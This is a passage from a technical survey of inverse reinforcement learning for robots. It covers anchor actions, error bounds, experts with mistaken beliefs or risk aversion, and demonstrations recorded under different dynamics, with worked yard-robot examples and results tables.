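Geng and colleagues' method, DeepPQR, estimates V from the anchor steps alone. GenPQR fits its Q to all the steps, so a neural network can use what it learns about one action to estimate Q for another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods in a five-action simulation, giving both the same policy estimate. The table shows the mean squared error of the learned reward, averaged over 100 runs.

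| Recording | Anchor steps | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trajectories, anchor in 16% of steps | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 trajectories, anchor in 16% of steps | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 trajectories, anchor in 25% of steps | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's large lead nearly disappears as anchor steps become plentiful. In the last row, both methods' rewards have a correlation of 0.73 with the true ones. With 40 actions instead of five, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a separate test with 1,000 trajectories, estimating the policy by plain classification instead of adversarial training cut GenPQR's error from 0.63 to 0.37.

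Few of the experiments described so far measured reward error, so this result is unusually direct evidence, but it provides little evidence about noise. Each action shifts the state by a fixed amount, and the outcome is random only when a move would leave the allowed region, in which case the simulator restarts the agent at a random point. Geng and colleagues' own simulation works the same way. Neither test shows how many recorded steps the regressions need when outcomes vary a lot. The fixed shifts also make it easy to predict one action's effects from another's, which would be harder if the actions had unrelated effects, as grasping and waiting might.

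Another experiment, with 20 actions, used the freedom to choose μ. It added a second data set that recorded states and rewards but not actions. These data give the average reward in each state under the expert's policy π, so μ can equal π and no action needs a known reward. With 5,000 extra trajectories the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor, but with 100 there was no gain. A robotics team might have such data if a supervisor had scored how well the work was going without logging the commands.

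### How much data recovery takes

GenPQR comes with a bound on the root-mean-square error of the reward. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

C/(1−γ) · [ε + √(d₁/n) + √(d₂/(p·n))].

Here n is the number of recorded steps, and d₁ and d₂ measure how flexible the regression and the classifier are. The number ε measures how large the regression's error can be even with unlimited data, p is a lower limit on the action probabilities, and C measures how well the recording covers the actions in μ. If ε is zero, quadrupling the data halves the bound.

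The constants can be very large. If the anchor's probability falls to 2% in some state, C is at least 50 and 1/√p at least 7. With γ = 0.9, the classifier's term is then multiplied by about 3,500. The real error may be far smaller than this upper bound, but the bound shows why a rare anchor is a poor choice.

The bound also weights errors by how often the expert took each action. If the reward is wrong by 5 for an action taken in 1% of the steps and right everywhere else, its root-mean-square error is only 0.5. Large errors in the rewards of risky actions that the expert avoids can therefore add little to the overall error, even though those rewards may matter most once the risk is gone.

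*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* assumes only that Q varies smoothly with the state, not that a model of fixed size can represent the policy, so the rates it derives are slower. For states with d dimensions and smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives Q has), the squared error of its least-squares reward shrinks like N^(−2β/(2β+d)), again up to logarithmic factors. With β = 2, reducing this error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 10,000 times as much in 12 dimensions, such as the positions and velocities of six joints.

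A lower bound in the same paper has the same power of N. It covers rewards whose shaping function is fixed in advance, so it does not strictly apply to the least-squares reward, whose shaping function depends on the policy. But it shows that estimating the choice probabilities is this hard even for a learner who has the right shaping function.

The upper bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ), but it assumes exact averages over next states. When the transitions are unknown, the paper approximates these averages with a limited set of basis functions and estimates the remaining quantities from the recorded trajectory. The approximation error does include that factor, so long-term tasks become harder again.

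*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) constructs estimators whose errors are approximately normal in large samples, so engineers can put error bars on the estimates. The estimated quantities include the value of a given policy under a normalized reward and the value the expert could achieve if some actions were no longer available.

### Standing still as an anchor

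Anchors are easy to find in economics. Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to airlines, and an airline earns nothing from a market it stays out of. Standing still may be the equivalent for a wheeled robot in an empty yard, but a hovering drone uses up its battery, a robot that stops in a corridor blocks it, and an arm with no motor torque falls. A penalty for waiting would be harmless if it were the same everywhere, but these penalties depend on the state.

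If standing still leaves the state unchanged, the equation for V reduces to V(s) = −log π(still|s)/(1−γ), which the learner can solve without next states. But dividing by 1−γ makes the estimate sensitive to errors in the estimated policy. At γ = 0.99, halving the estimated probability of standing still adds 69 to the state's estimated value.

An action that ends the task avoids this. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, who can quit at any episode for a known reward of zero. Because nothing follows quitting, V(s) is −log π(quit|s), and errors do not build up. A stop button could serve the same purpose on a robot if operators sometimes pressed it in every kind of state, and if stopping were worth the same whether or not the gripper held a block.

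If skilled demonstrators never pause, or an engineer trims the pauses from a recording, DeepPQR has no anchor steps to learn from. GenPQR can still produce an answer, but clipping may determine it. Suppose the classifier gives standing still the minimum probability of 1% in every state. Then −log π(anchor|s) is 4.6 everywhere, V is 46 everywhere at γ = 0.9, and the recovered reward is log π(a|s) + 4.6. Apart from the constant, this is the same reward that led to copying the yard operator's detour even after the ground had dried.

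Asking the operator to add some pauses would provide data on what happens when the robot stands still, such as how often a block slips out. But this would solve only part of the problem, because the method uses the frequency of pauses to estimate how much the operator had to gain by moving, and that frequency would now reflect the engineer's request.

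## Experts who misjudge the noise or dislike it

Classification and regression recover the right reward only if the expert expects the outcomes shown in the recording and cares about the average outcome. People can violate both conditions. An operator who avoids a slippery path may dislike the path itself, overestimate the chance of slipping, or be risk-averse, preferring a predictable route to an uncertain one with the same average reward.

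### Three explanations for one detour

Suppose the true slip probability in the yard is 0.2. As before, the detour has a reward of −3, the ditch costs 10, and the operator takes the detour 88% of the time. The short path must therefore be worth −5 to the operator. Three different operators could value it that way:

| Operator | Reward of the short path | Believed slip probability | Cost assigned to the risk | Total |
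|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the path | −3 | 0.2 | 2 | −5 |
| Overestimates slipping | −1 | 0.4 | 4 | −5 |
| Averse to risk | −1 | 0.2 | 4 | −5 |

The risk-averse operator judges a gamble by the average of the worst half of its outcomes, a measure economists call conditional value at risk (CVaR). Slips make up 20% of all outcomes and 40% of the worst half, so the average penalty is 4. If r is the path's reward, p the believed slip probability and α the fraction of outcomes that the operator considers (at least p), the path is worth r − 10p/α. A risk-neutral operator has α = 1. Choices on wet ground reveal only this value, so observing more of them cannot separate r, p and α.

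Under the usual assumptions, only the first explanation is possible. Rawat and Rust say that both economics and inverse reinforcement learning assume people maximise expected reward. A second assumption, rational expectations, rules out false beliefs. An observer who makes both assumptions infers a reward of −3 for all three operators. If the ground dried and the operators knew it, the first operator would take the short path half the time and the other two would take it 88% of the time.

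Which explanation is right also matters while the ground stays wet. With a reward of −1 and the correct slip probability, a risk-neutral robot would take the short path half the time. That would suit the operator who had overestimated the danger, but it would expose the risk-averse operator's robot to the gamble that operator wanted to avoid.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats this as a general problem. A learner infers rewards by inverting an assumed model of behaviour, but a perfectly accurate model of a person is very hard to write down.

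### Estimating what the expert believed

Wei and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the expert's own transition function P̂ together from fixed data. The expert is soft-optimal under P̂, which may be wrong. Their prior favours versions of P̂ that give high probability to the recorded transitions, and a number λ sets how strongly. The most probable combination of reward and P̂ maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

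log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a).

A large λ means the engineer trusts the expert to know the true transition probabilities. When SERD uses a single transition function for both the expert's beliefs and the true dynamics, its objective equals this one with λ = 1, although Wei and colleagues treat SERD as the case with little or no prior.

In the earlier one-step example, the action worked 80% of the time but the expert believed it worked 40% of the time. When the reward is known, the estimated success rate is 0.45 with λ = 0.1, 0.68 with λ = 1 (as before), and 0.78 with λ = 10. As λ increases, the estimate moves from the expert's belief toward the true rate.

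When the reward is unknown and unrestricted, λ loses this role. Wei and colleagues prove that for any other transition function P′, adding

−γ Σ (P′(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′)

to the reward leaves the expert's policy unchanged. In the yard, raising the believed slip probability from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 2 to the path's reward, which turns the operator who dislikes the path into the one who overestimates slipping. Both fit the choices perfectly, so only the second term of the objective can decide between them. With any positive λ, however small, it selects the slip rate in the recording. The method would therefore conclude that a mistaken operator dislikes the path. The value of λ matters only where something restricts the reward, such as a limited set of features, or where the recording has no data.

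### Why trusting the expert makes the robot cautious

The lack of data in some places is the basis of the paper's main argument. For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), with the average taken under P̂. Suppose λ is large enough to make P̂ accurate on the recorded steps. When the learner adds up the discounted terms along the expert's trajectories, the values of successive states then cancel, leaving approximately

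(the expert's discounted reward) − V(s₀).

V(s₀) is the expected value of the learner's policy from the starting state under P̂. The learner can improve the fit by lowering V(s₀). The prior stops P̂ from changing where there are data, so P̂ becomes pessimistic everywhere else, and the policy learns to avoid those places.

For example, suppose the yard has a third route that nobody ever took. If P̂ predicts that every robot on that route ends up in the ditch, V(s₀) falls and no recorded transition contradicts this prediction. Such pessimism is sensible protection for a robot that cannot run trials, and Viano and colleagues also plan for unfavourable dynamics, though for a different purpose. But P̂ then no longer plausibly describes what the operator thinks, since the operator may have avoided the third route because of its noise without ever thinking it dangerous.

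The algorithm repeats three updates. It first improves the policy by running soft actor-critic in P̂, which is represented by an ensemble of seven networks. It then simulates trajectories from the same states, raising the reward along those that start with the expert's recorded actions and lowering it along those that start with the learner's actions. Finally, it adjusts P̂ to fit the recorded transitions and to make the expert's actions lead to more valuable states and the learner's to less valuable ones. A second version, for large λ, drops the part that makes P̂ more favourable to the expert's actions. In the locomotion tests, fitting the transitions had 100 times the weight of the other part of the P̂ update.

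### A grid and three simulated robots

The first test used a five-by-five grid without transition noise, where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. The learner represented the reward as a probability distribution over cells, and the true reward put all the probability on the goal. From 100 demonstrations, the method assigned the goal a probability of 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. A two-stage method that fitted the dynamics first and then froze them assigned it 0.36. With the smallest λ, P̂ also allowed illegal diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. The expert in this test had no false beliefs, so the learner had wrongly attributed the expert's good choices to optimistic beliefs.

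Wei and colleagues tested locomotion on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They learned the reward from 10 expert trajectories, and the dynamics and policy from one of three larger sets of recorded transitions, which differed in how well they covered the expert's behaviour. Each method trained without new trials. After the last round of training, they tested each policy for 10 episodes and averaged the results over five random seeds.

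They compared their two versions with behaviour cloning (which predicts the expert's action directly), ValueDICE, CLARE and a two-stage maximum-likelihood method called ML-IRL. One of the new versions did best in six of the nine combinations of robot and data set, and came very close in two more. ML-IRL clearly won the remaining one, HalfCheetah with the medium-replay data set. Entering two versions gives the new method two chances to win each comparison, so the count slightly overstates its advantage. The first version beat the more cautious one in seven of the nine cases, although its training was less stable.

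These results support the argument about robustness. They provide little evidence about mistaken experts, because the experts in the tests had no false beliefs and the tests measured only returns. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) comes closer to testing beliefs. Its learner trains an ensemble of agents across many possible task settings, then searches for the settings under which an agent would best reproduce the data. It recovered a simulated agent's reward and the dynamics that agent assumed. The range of settings covered in advance has to include the right ones. The simulated agent also followed the method's model, so the test does not show that people do.

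### Separating risk attitude from reward

Other methods assume that the expert knows the transition probabilities, and try to learn the expert's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model the expert with a reward and a separate utility function U. The expert maximises the average of U(total reward). If U flattens out at high totals, extra reward matters less as the total grows, so the expert avoids gambles. If transitions are deterministic, U does not affect which policy is best, because any increasing U ranks guaranteed totals in the same order.

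Such an expert may act differently in the same state depending on the reward collected so far. A person who already has €1,000 may give up a guaranteed €50 for a chance of €150, while a person with nothing may take the €50. The soft-optimal policy in the earlier sections cannot represent this, because it depends only on the current state. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their lab what they would do in a small decision problem with money as the reward and all the probabilities given. Ten gave answers that depended on the money already collected, though this count may include people who were simply inconsistent.

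Even when the reward is known, demonstrations in one environment are consistent with many utilities, some of which predict different behaviour when the transition function changes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal behaviour in every possible environment would determine the utility U. Their proof shows that variety helps, but does not establish how few environments would be enough. They leave learning the reward and U together as an open problem.

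*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) infers both a cost function and a risk measure from people's driving. The inferred risk measures ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral, and the model matched the drivers' behaviour better than a risk-neutral one, especially when a collision was possible. The better fit is good evidence that something besides average cost influenced the drivers, but overestimating the chance of a collision could produce the same caution as risk aversion.

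In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated users with known true rewards. The users compared pairs of robot actions near pedestrians, and the distribution of outcomes for each action came from 50 simulated runs. Some users followed prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give extra weight to losses and rare events. Under one of the paper's settings, a 1% chance counts as about 8%.

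For users who were not risk-neutral, a learner that assumed risk neutrality chose much worse actions than one that fitted the prospect-theory parameters along with the reward, and more data did not close the gap. For risk-neutral users, the simpler learner did better, because fitting the extra parameters only made learning less efficient. By design, both the learners and the users knew the outcome probabilities, so the experiment did not test the effect of false beliefs.

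### When the reward itself is random

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as random. The same action in the same state may receive different rewards, so the learner estimates a reward distribution for each state-action pair, such as a Gaussian with its own mean and variance.

Matching average returns cannot reveal the variance. Suppose the expert's four returns are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the learner's are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The averages are equal. Wu and colleagues instead use first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall below that threshold. Everyone who prefers more to less then prefers it, whatever their attitude to risk. The learner looks for rewards under which the expert's returns dominate its own, and it measures violations by

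∫ max(0, F_π⁻¹(v) − F_E⁻¹(v)) dv,

where v runs from 0 to 1, and F_π⁻¹(v) and F_E⁻¹(v) are the returns that the learner and expert stay at or below with probability v. In practice, the algorithm sorts both sets of returns, pairs them by rank and averages the learner's leads. In the example the leads are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the violation is 0.5.

The reward update reduces this violation and stays close to a prior. The policy update maximises a risk measure plus an entropy bonus. The researchers choose the risk measure in advance, usually the average of the worst 5% of returns, so the method does not learn the expert's attitude to risk.

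In a grid test, the agent could walk to a reliable reward or to one drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. A risk-averse expert chose the reliable one in nine of ten demonstrations. The method located both rewards and detected the variance of the random one, while a Bayesian baseline did not detect the variance. The choices alone cannot establish that variance, because an agent that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes values this Gaussian at 1 − 2.06 = −1.06, the same as a certain reward of −1.06. The remaining information must come from the assumed risk measure, the prior and the form of the reward distribution.

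The second test used 159 sequences of mouse behaviour, with recorded dopamine levels as a stand-in for reward. The average inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, and the skewed version of the model matched the shape of the dopamine distribution better than the baseline did.

The third used simulated robots with occasional penalties. Whenever HalfCheetah exceeded a speed limit, for example, it had a 10% chance per step of losing 70 points. The researchers trained risk-averse experts and gave each learner 10 trajectories. The table shows average returns over five seeds.

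| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| Distributional method, Gaussian rewards | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |

The new method nearly matched the experts, but it relied on prior information that they were risk-averse. With a strongly risk-seeking measure, its HalfCheetah score fell to 445. The appendix gives 3,540 for the setting that scores 3,469 in the main results. The appendix entry has the same mean and spread as the expert's score, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

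None of these experiments can separate random rewards from random transitions. In the mouse model, the action is the next behaviour, so it determines the next state. In the robot tests, the researchers randomised the penalties but added no noise to the movements. The algorithm also computes the learner's returns using states from the expert's recording, so those returns leave out the different states the learner's own actions would have led to.

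In the yard, a 20% chance of landing in a ditch worth −10 gives the same distribution of returns as a 20% chance of a −10 penalty on the path itself. A recording that shows the robot in the ditch is evidence for the first explanation. If the recording shows only that the robot reached the gate, the two can't be distinguished, even though drying the ground would remove only the risk of the ditch.

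### Questions that separate the explanations

An engineer who can question the operator, or change the conditions, can do better. For the three operators in the yard, the model predicts:

| | Dislikes the path | Overestimates slipping | Averse to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip rate the operator predicts | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Takes the short path now | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Takes it if told that slips never happen | 50% | 88% | 88% |
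| Takes it if told that slips happen 10% of the time | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Takes it after learning the true rate by practice | 12% | 50% | 12% |

Asking for a prediction is easiest, but it identifies only an operator who is mistaken about the odds, and people may say one number and act on another. Choices under known odds are the most informative. A real operator may combine all three motives, in which case the engineer can estimate r from choices at stated odds of zero, α from choices at stated odds of 20%, and p from the operator's original choices. This assumes that the operator believes the stated odds and that the engineer knows the value of the detour and the ditch. If prospect theory is right, α also changes with the odds, so the engineer would need to ask about several different odds. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues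 (2019) chose which disturbances to show an expert to expose the limits of the expert's risk attitude, and found that this sped up learning.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* infers people's beliefs about dynamics from their actions in tasks with known rewards, without asking about probability. The 12 participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft at nine possible sites. They played as if they underestimated gravity, and the fitted model of their beliefs had a slower game speed than the real one. When software replaced each command with one that would produce the outcome the player seemed to expect, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Several tasks are necessary because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behavior in a single task. The study examined beliefs about how the craft moves and did not test whether people misjudge the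 probability of a failure.

Practice may correct such beliefs slowly. Without assistance, the players tended to disagree that they had improved over time (an average rating of 3.1 out of 7). An operator who avoids the short path would see few slips there, so the engineer would have to assign practice runs on it while it is wet. If the operator still avoids it afterwards, demonstrations on dry ground can distinguish dislike from risk aversion, because attitudes to risk have no effect when outcomes are certain.

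## Demonstrations recorded under different dynamics from the robot's own

A demonstrator who judges the odds correctly can still mislead a robot if those odds apply to a different machine. Suppose the operator recorded the yard demonstrations with a robot on worn tyres, and the company then bought one with better grip. The recording shows how often the old robot slid into the ditch, and the new one may slide at a different rate.

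Viano and colleagues analyse this situation in their paper on robust inverse reinforcement learning, posted in 2020 and revised in 2021. The expert and the learner share the same states, actions and reward, but have different transition functions, T_E and T_L. The learner knows T_L but not T_E, and cannot run trials on the expert's machine.

The learner receives only the expert's state visits ρ(s), the discounted share of time spent in each state. Among the policies that produce the same visits under its own dynamics, it looks for the one with the highest causal entropy. Viano and colleagues leave out the expert's actions because matching how often the expert took each action in each state would require copying the expert's policy, and the same policy generally leads to different states under different dynamics. For the same reason, they assume that the reward depends only on the state.

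### What a mismatch can cost

They measure the mismatch by the L1 distance between the two transition functions, at the state and action where the two differ most:

d = max over s and a of Σ |T_L(s′|s,a) − T_E(s′|s,a)|.

If one robot slips 20% of the time and the other 21%, d is 0.02, because the probability of slipping rises by 0.01 and the probability of not slipping falls by 0.01. Viano and colleagues compare the learner with an ideal one that saw an expert on the learner's own machine. If both learners can match the visits they saw, their true returns differ by at most

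γ R_max d / (1−γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward per step.

For R_max = 1, a difference of one percentage point in the slip rate (d = 0.02) gives a bound of 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where returns can differ by at most 20. At γ = 0.99, the bound is almost useless because it rises to 198, while returns can differ by at most 200.

The proof uses the fact that two policies with the same state visits have the same return when the reward depends only on the state. A learner that matches the expert's state visits therefore gets the same return as the expert did on the old machine, while the ideal learner gets the highest return possible on the new one. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns on the two machines.

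The loss comes closer to the bound when the risk arises more often. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and −1 per step from then on. The old robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step, and the new one never falls by accident. At γ = 0.99, the old robot's best return is about 0.5 and the new one's is about 100, so the loss is about half the bound. If the same risk arises only once, at the start, the loss is about 2.

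These figures apply to an expert who always takes the best action. For a soft-optimal expert, Viano and colleagues add a term that grows with the square root of d. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.02, that term alone exceeds 400, so the bound is uninformative.

They suggest using the main bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment must be. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1% of the possible range would require slip probabilities that agree to within about 0.0001. Simulators can be useful in practice with much less accuracy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) separates the gap between a simulator and the real world from the resulting gap in a policy's performance, and notes that the first gap cannot be eliminated and does not need to be.

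### Copying the expert's accidents

Viano and colleagues' smallest example has a start state, a goal and a trap. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and reaching the trap gives −1. One action heads for the goal and the other leads directly to the trap. The first action always reaches the goal on the new robot, but on the old one it ends in the trap with probability ε.

The expert always heads for the goal. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, it reaches the goal 80% of the time and earns 5.4 on average. The new robot never has accidents, so it could earn 9 by doing the same. Standard causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead makes it match the recorded visits, which it can do only by choosing the trap 20% of the time, so it also earns 5.4. The loss of 3.6 equals γd/(1−γ), so it is proportional to the mismatch d.

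The fitted reward still ranks the goal above the trap, so a robot that always took the best action under it would earn the full 9. But always taking the best action fails as a remedy if accidents are more common than successes. At ε = 0.6, heading for the goal is still the expert's best choice, but the expert ends up in the trap 60% of the time. The fitted reward then ranks the trap above the goal, and a robot that maximised it would drive into the trap every time.

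*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the causal-entropy model still yields a reward that ranks policies correctly when the learner assumes the wrong entropy weight. This guarantee does not extend to any other error in the model of the expert.

An engineer who knew T_E could avoid the problem by fitting the reward under T_E and then planning with T_L. In the example, this would earn the new robot 9 for either value of ε. Viano and colleagues also consider this strategy. When T_E is unknown, however, the engineer has to guess an environment in which to fit the reward. Different guesses give different rewards, and the engineer cannot tell from the recorded visits alone which is right.

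### When no policy can match the visits

The bound applies only if some policy on the new machine can reproduce the expert's visits. Any such policy must satisfy, for every state,

ρ(s) = (1−γ)P₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′) π(a|s′) T_L(s|s′,a),

where P₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. The learner knows everything here except π, so these are linear equations. Viano and colleagues state that a matching policy exists exactly when the equations have a solution whose action probabilities sum to 1 in each state. An engineer can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

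The check is necessary but not sufficient, because it allows negative probabilities. Suppose the two robots in the example were swapped, so that the old one never fails and the new one fails 20% of the time. The expert would then always reach the goal, which the new robot cannot do. The equations would still have a solution, in which the new robot heads for the goal 125% of the time and for the trap −25% of the time. The paper also offers a simpler condition, that the matrix of equations has full rank, but this can never hold because one of the equations always follows from the others.

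A more intuitive test follows from the proof of the bound. If the expert's return is higher than any policy can achieve on the new machine, no policy there can match the expert's visits. The bound therefore applies only when the new machine is at least as good as the old one for the task.

*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, points out that a robot whose torque limits or friction differ from the demonstrator's may have no action that produces the demonstrator's next state. It describes a method that trains a model to recognise steps the robot cannot reproduce and discards the demonstrations that contain them. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the learner cannot represent the expert's policy.

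### An opponent that causes the accidents

The robust method adds an opponent during training so that the robot no longer has to imitate accidents. At each step, the robot's policy chooses the action with probability α, and the opponent chooses it with probability 1 − α. The opponent chooses from the same actions as the robot and tries to minimize the return.

This setup stands in for planning against the worst transition function in the set

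α T_L + (1−α) T̄,

where T̄ can be any transition function at all. If T_L is deterministic, the set contains every transition function within an L1 distance of 2(1−α) from T_L, so a small enough α brings the expert's machine into it. The opponent is weaker than the worst T̄ because it can only send the robot where one of the robot's own actions would. In return, the learner needs no transition function other than T_L.

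Write a for the robot's action and b for the opponent's. For a given reward, the algorithm solves

Q(s,a,b) = r(s) + γ [α E(V(s′)|s,a) + (1−α) E(V(s′)|s,b)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(min over b of Q(s,a,b)).

These are the soft Bellman equations with an opponent that picks the worst b. The algorithm then computes how often the robot and opponent together visit each state, raises the reward of states they visit less often than the expert did, lowers the reward of the others, and repeats. After training, the engineer discards the opponent.

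In the example with ε = 0.2, an opponent that acts 20% of the time accounts for all the recorded accidents, so the robot itself can always head for the goal:

| Policy | Heads for the goal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert on the old robot | 100% | 5.4 |
| New robot, standard method | 80% | 5.4 |
| New robot, robust method, α = 0.9 | 89% | 7.0 |
| New robot, robust method, α = 0.8 | 100% | 9.0 |

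When α is below 0.8, the opponent causes more accidents than the recording contains, so no policy matches the recorded visits exactly. In this example, the robot still learns to head for the goal because the algorithm keeps raising the goal's reward.

For problems in general, the robust method's guarantee is weaker than the standard method's. Its bound is the standard one plus 2(1−α)R_max/(1−γ)², because the deployed policy is not the mixture that matched the expert. At γ = 0.9 and d = 0.02, the appropriate α is 0.99, and the bound is 3.8 instead of 1.8. Viano and colleagues derive another bound for cases where no policy can match the visits. In those cases the robust method can have the better guarantee, but the recommended α depends on the expert's unknown transition function.

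### Grids with different amounts of noise

Viano and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and on Objectworld, a grid whose rewards depend on the distance to coloured objects. With some probability, a move takes the robot to a random cell anywhere on the grid instead of the intended one. They set this probability to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 for the expert and to 0, 0.05 or 0.1 for the learner. They tried α values of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, and scored each learned policy by its true return under the learner's noise.

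The standard method's return fell steadily as the expert's noise rose above the learner's. The robust method's return stayed much more stable and was often close to that of a policy computed from the true reward. This is encouraging because the opponent can only move the robot to a neighbouring cell, which makes it a poor model of the actual noise. The robust method also did significantly better in another grid, where the reward had only three features. But the main plots show results for whichever α performed best under the true reward.

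When the expert's noise was low, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, which Viano and colleagues attribute to the conservatism of robust training. If the expert's machine is more reliable than the learner's, adding an opponent also makes the learner's training conditions less like the expert's. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises worst-case planning in general as too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. It points to less conservative methods that optimise an average over part of the set of possible transition functions.

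The continuous test used a robust version of relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It trains the robot and opponent by trial and error, and draws trajectories from their current mixture rather than from a fixed sampling policy. The agent has to cross a square without passing too close to a penalty at the centre. With probability ε, the agent moves a short way towards the centre instead of following its command. The robust version did better than the standard one on average over five random seeds.

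This test favours the robust method more than the grids did, because the noise always pushes the agent towards the penalty, as an opponent would. The reward features also included every term of the true reward. Both sets of tests compared only returns, not the learned rewards.

### Choosing α without knowing the mismatch

The best choice is 1 − α = d/2, which requires knowing d, the distance between the expert's dynamics and the robot's. The learner has no recording of the expert's actions and no access to the expert's machine, so the engineer has to guess α unless they have outside information. Viano and colleagues suggest estimating the expert's transition function with another method, such as SERD, and using the robust method to handle the remaining error. But SERD needs the expert's actions, which the robust method was designed to work without.

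In the grid tests, with learner noise of 0.05, the return for α = 0.95 began to fall once the expert's noise passed 0.1, and the return for α = 0.9 began to fall at 0.15. Beyond those points, returns declined roughly in proportion to the mismatch, as they did for the standard method. Below them, an opponent stronger than necessary lowered returns slightly. On these grids, overestimating the mismatch therefore lowered returns less than underestimating it.

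An engineer may know which machine is less reliable without knowing by how much. When the expert's machine was more reliable, the standard method generally remained stable, so there was little reason to add an opponent.

### Different gravity, density and friction

Gangwani and Peng's indirect imitation learning (I2L) also learns from the expert's states alone, but it needs no α. The learner runs its own trials, and a neural network scores each one by how closely its states resemble the expert's. I2L keeps the five best trials and gives them to AIRL in place of the demonstrations. The actions in these trials come from the learner's own machine, so they have the effects that AIRL assumes.

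They tested I2L in the MuJoCo simulator with one demonstration of 1,000 states, after halving the gravity, doubling the robot's density or tripling its joint friction. The table compares it with GAIfO, a 2018 version of GAIL that uses pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. Scores are averages of eight runs.

| Method and conditions | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
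| GAIfO, same dynamics | 5,082 | 3,122 | 2,121 | 3,452 |
| GAIfO, half gravity | 1,518 | 2,995 | 1,683 | 594 |
| I2L, same dynamics | 5,240 | 4,107 | 2,751 | 3,320 |
| I2L, half gravity | 4,155 | 3,547 | 2,566 | 1,617 |

With doubled density, the score of a GAIL version that compares single states fell from 5,974 to 923 on HalfCheetah, while I2L's fell only from 5,240 to 3,975. I2L still lost half its score on Ant.

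These tests changed the robots' mechanics but added no transition noise, and they measured only behaviour. The score that AIRL learns here approximates log π for the stored trials, so it is unsuitable as a reward for a third robot.

### Rewards shared between simulators and robot bodies

Work from 2025 and 2026 often rewards changes in the world that different bodies can bring about, instead of inferring a reward from the expert's choices. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) records how an object moves while a person handles it, then rewards a robot for moving the object along the same path. The robot learns its own way of doing this in simulation and is then tested on physical hardware. This reward does not depend on how a human hand works, but using it assumes that the path itself is what the person wanted. If the person took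 a detour to avoid dropping the object, a robot with a firmer grip would copy the detour unnecessarily.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) uses 20 tasks with a simulated multi-fingered hand to learn which variables matter for a task and how they affect one another. It then builds rewards for single-arm robots in a different physics engine without first collecting data there. Success rates were 64% for picking up a cube, 89% for opening a cabinet door and 80% for turning a tap. The method transferred to a very different robot body, but only for tasks whose relevant variables the model already represented.

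Other researchers train one reward model on recordings from many robots. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Its model learns to estimate how far a task has progressed and to judge which of two recordings shows the better attempt, so it can also learn from failures. In tests on physical robots, policies that used it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. *RoboReward* (2026) compares how well 22 existing vision-language models, which take images and text as input, work as reward functions across many tasks and robot bodies.

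Progress, however, also depends on the dynamics. Liang and colleagues label each frame of an expert recording by the fraction of the recording that has passed. If an unreliable gripper needs three attempts at a grasp, the lift comes later and gets a higher label than with a reliable gripper. Training on many robots may average out such differences, but the label still resembles a value more than a reward.

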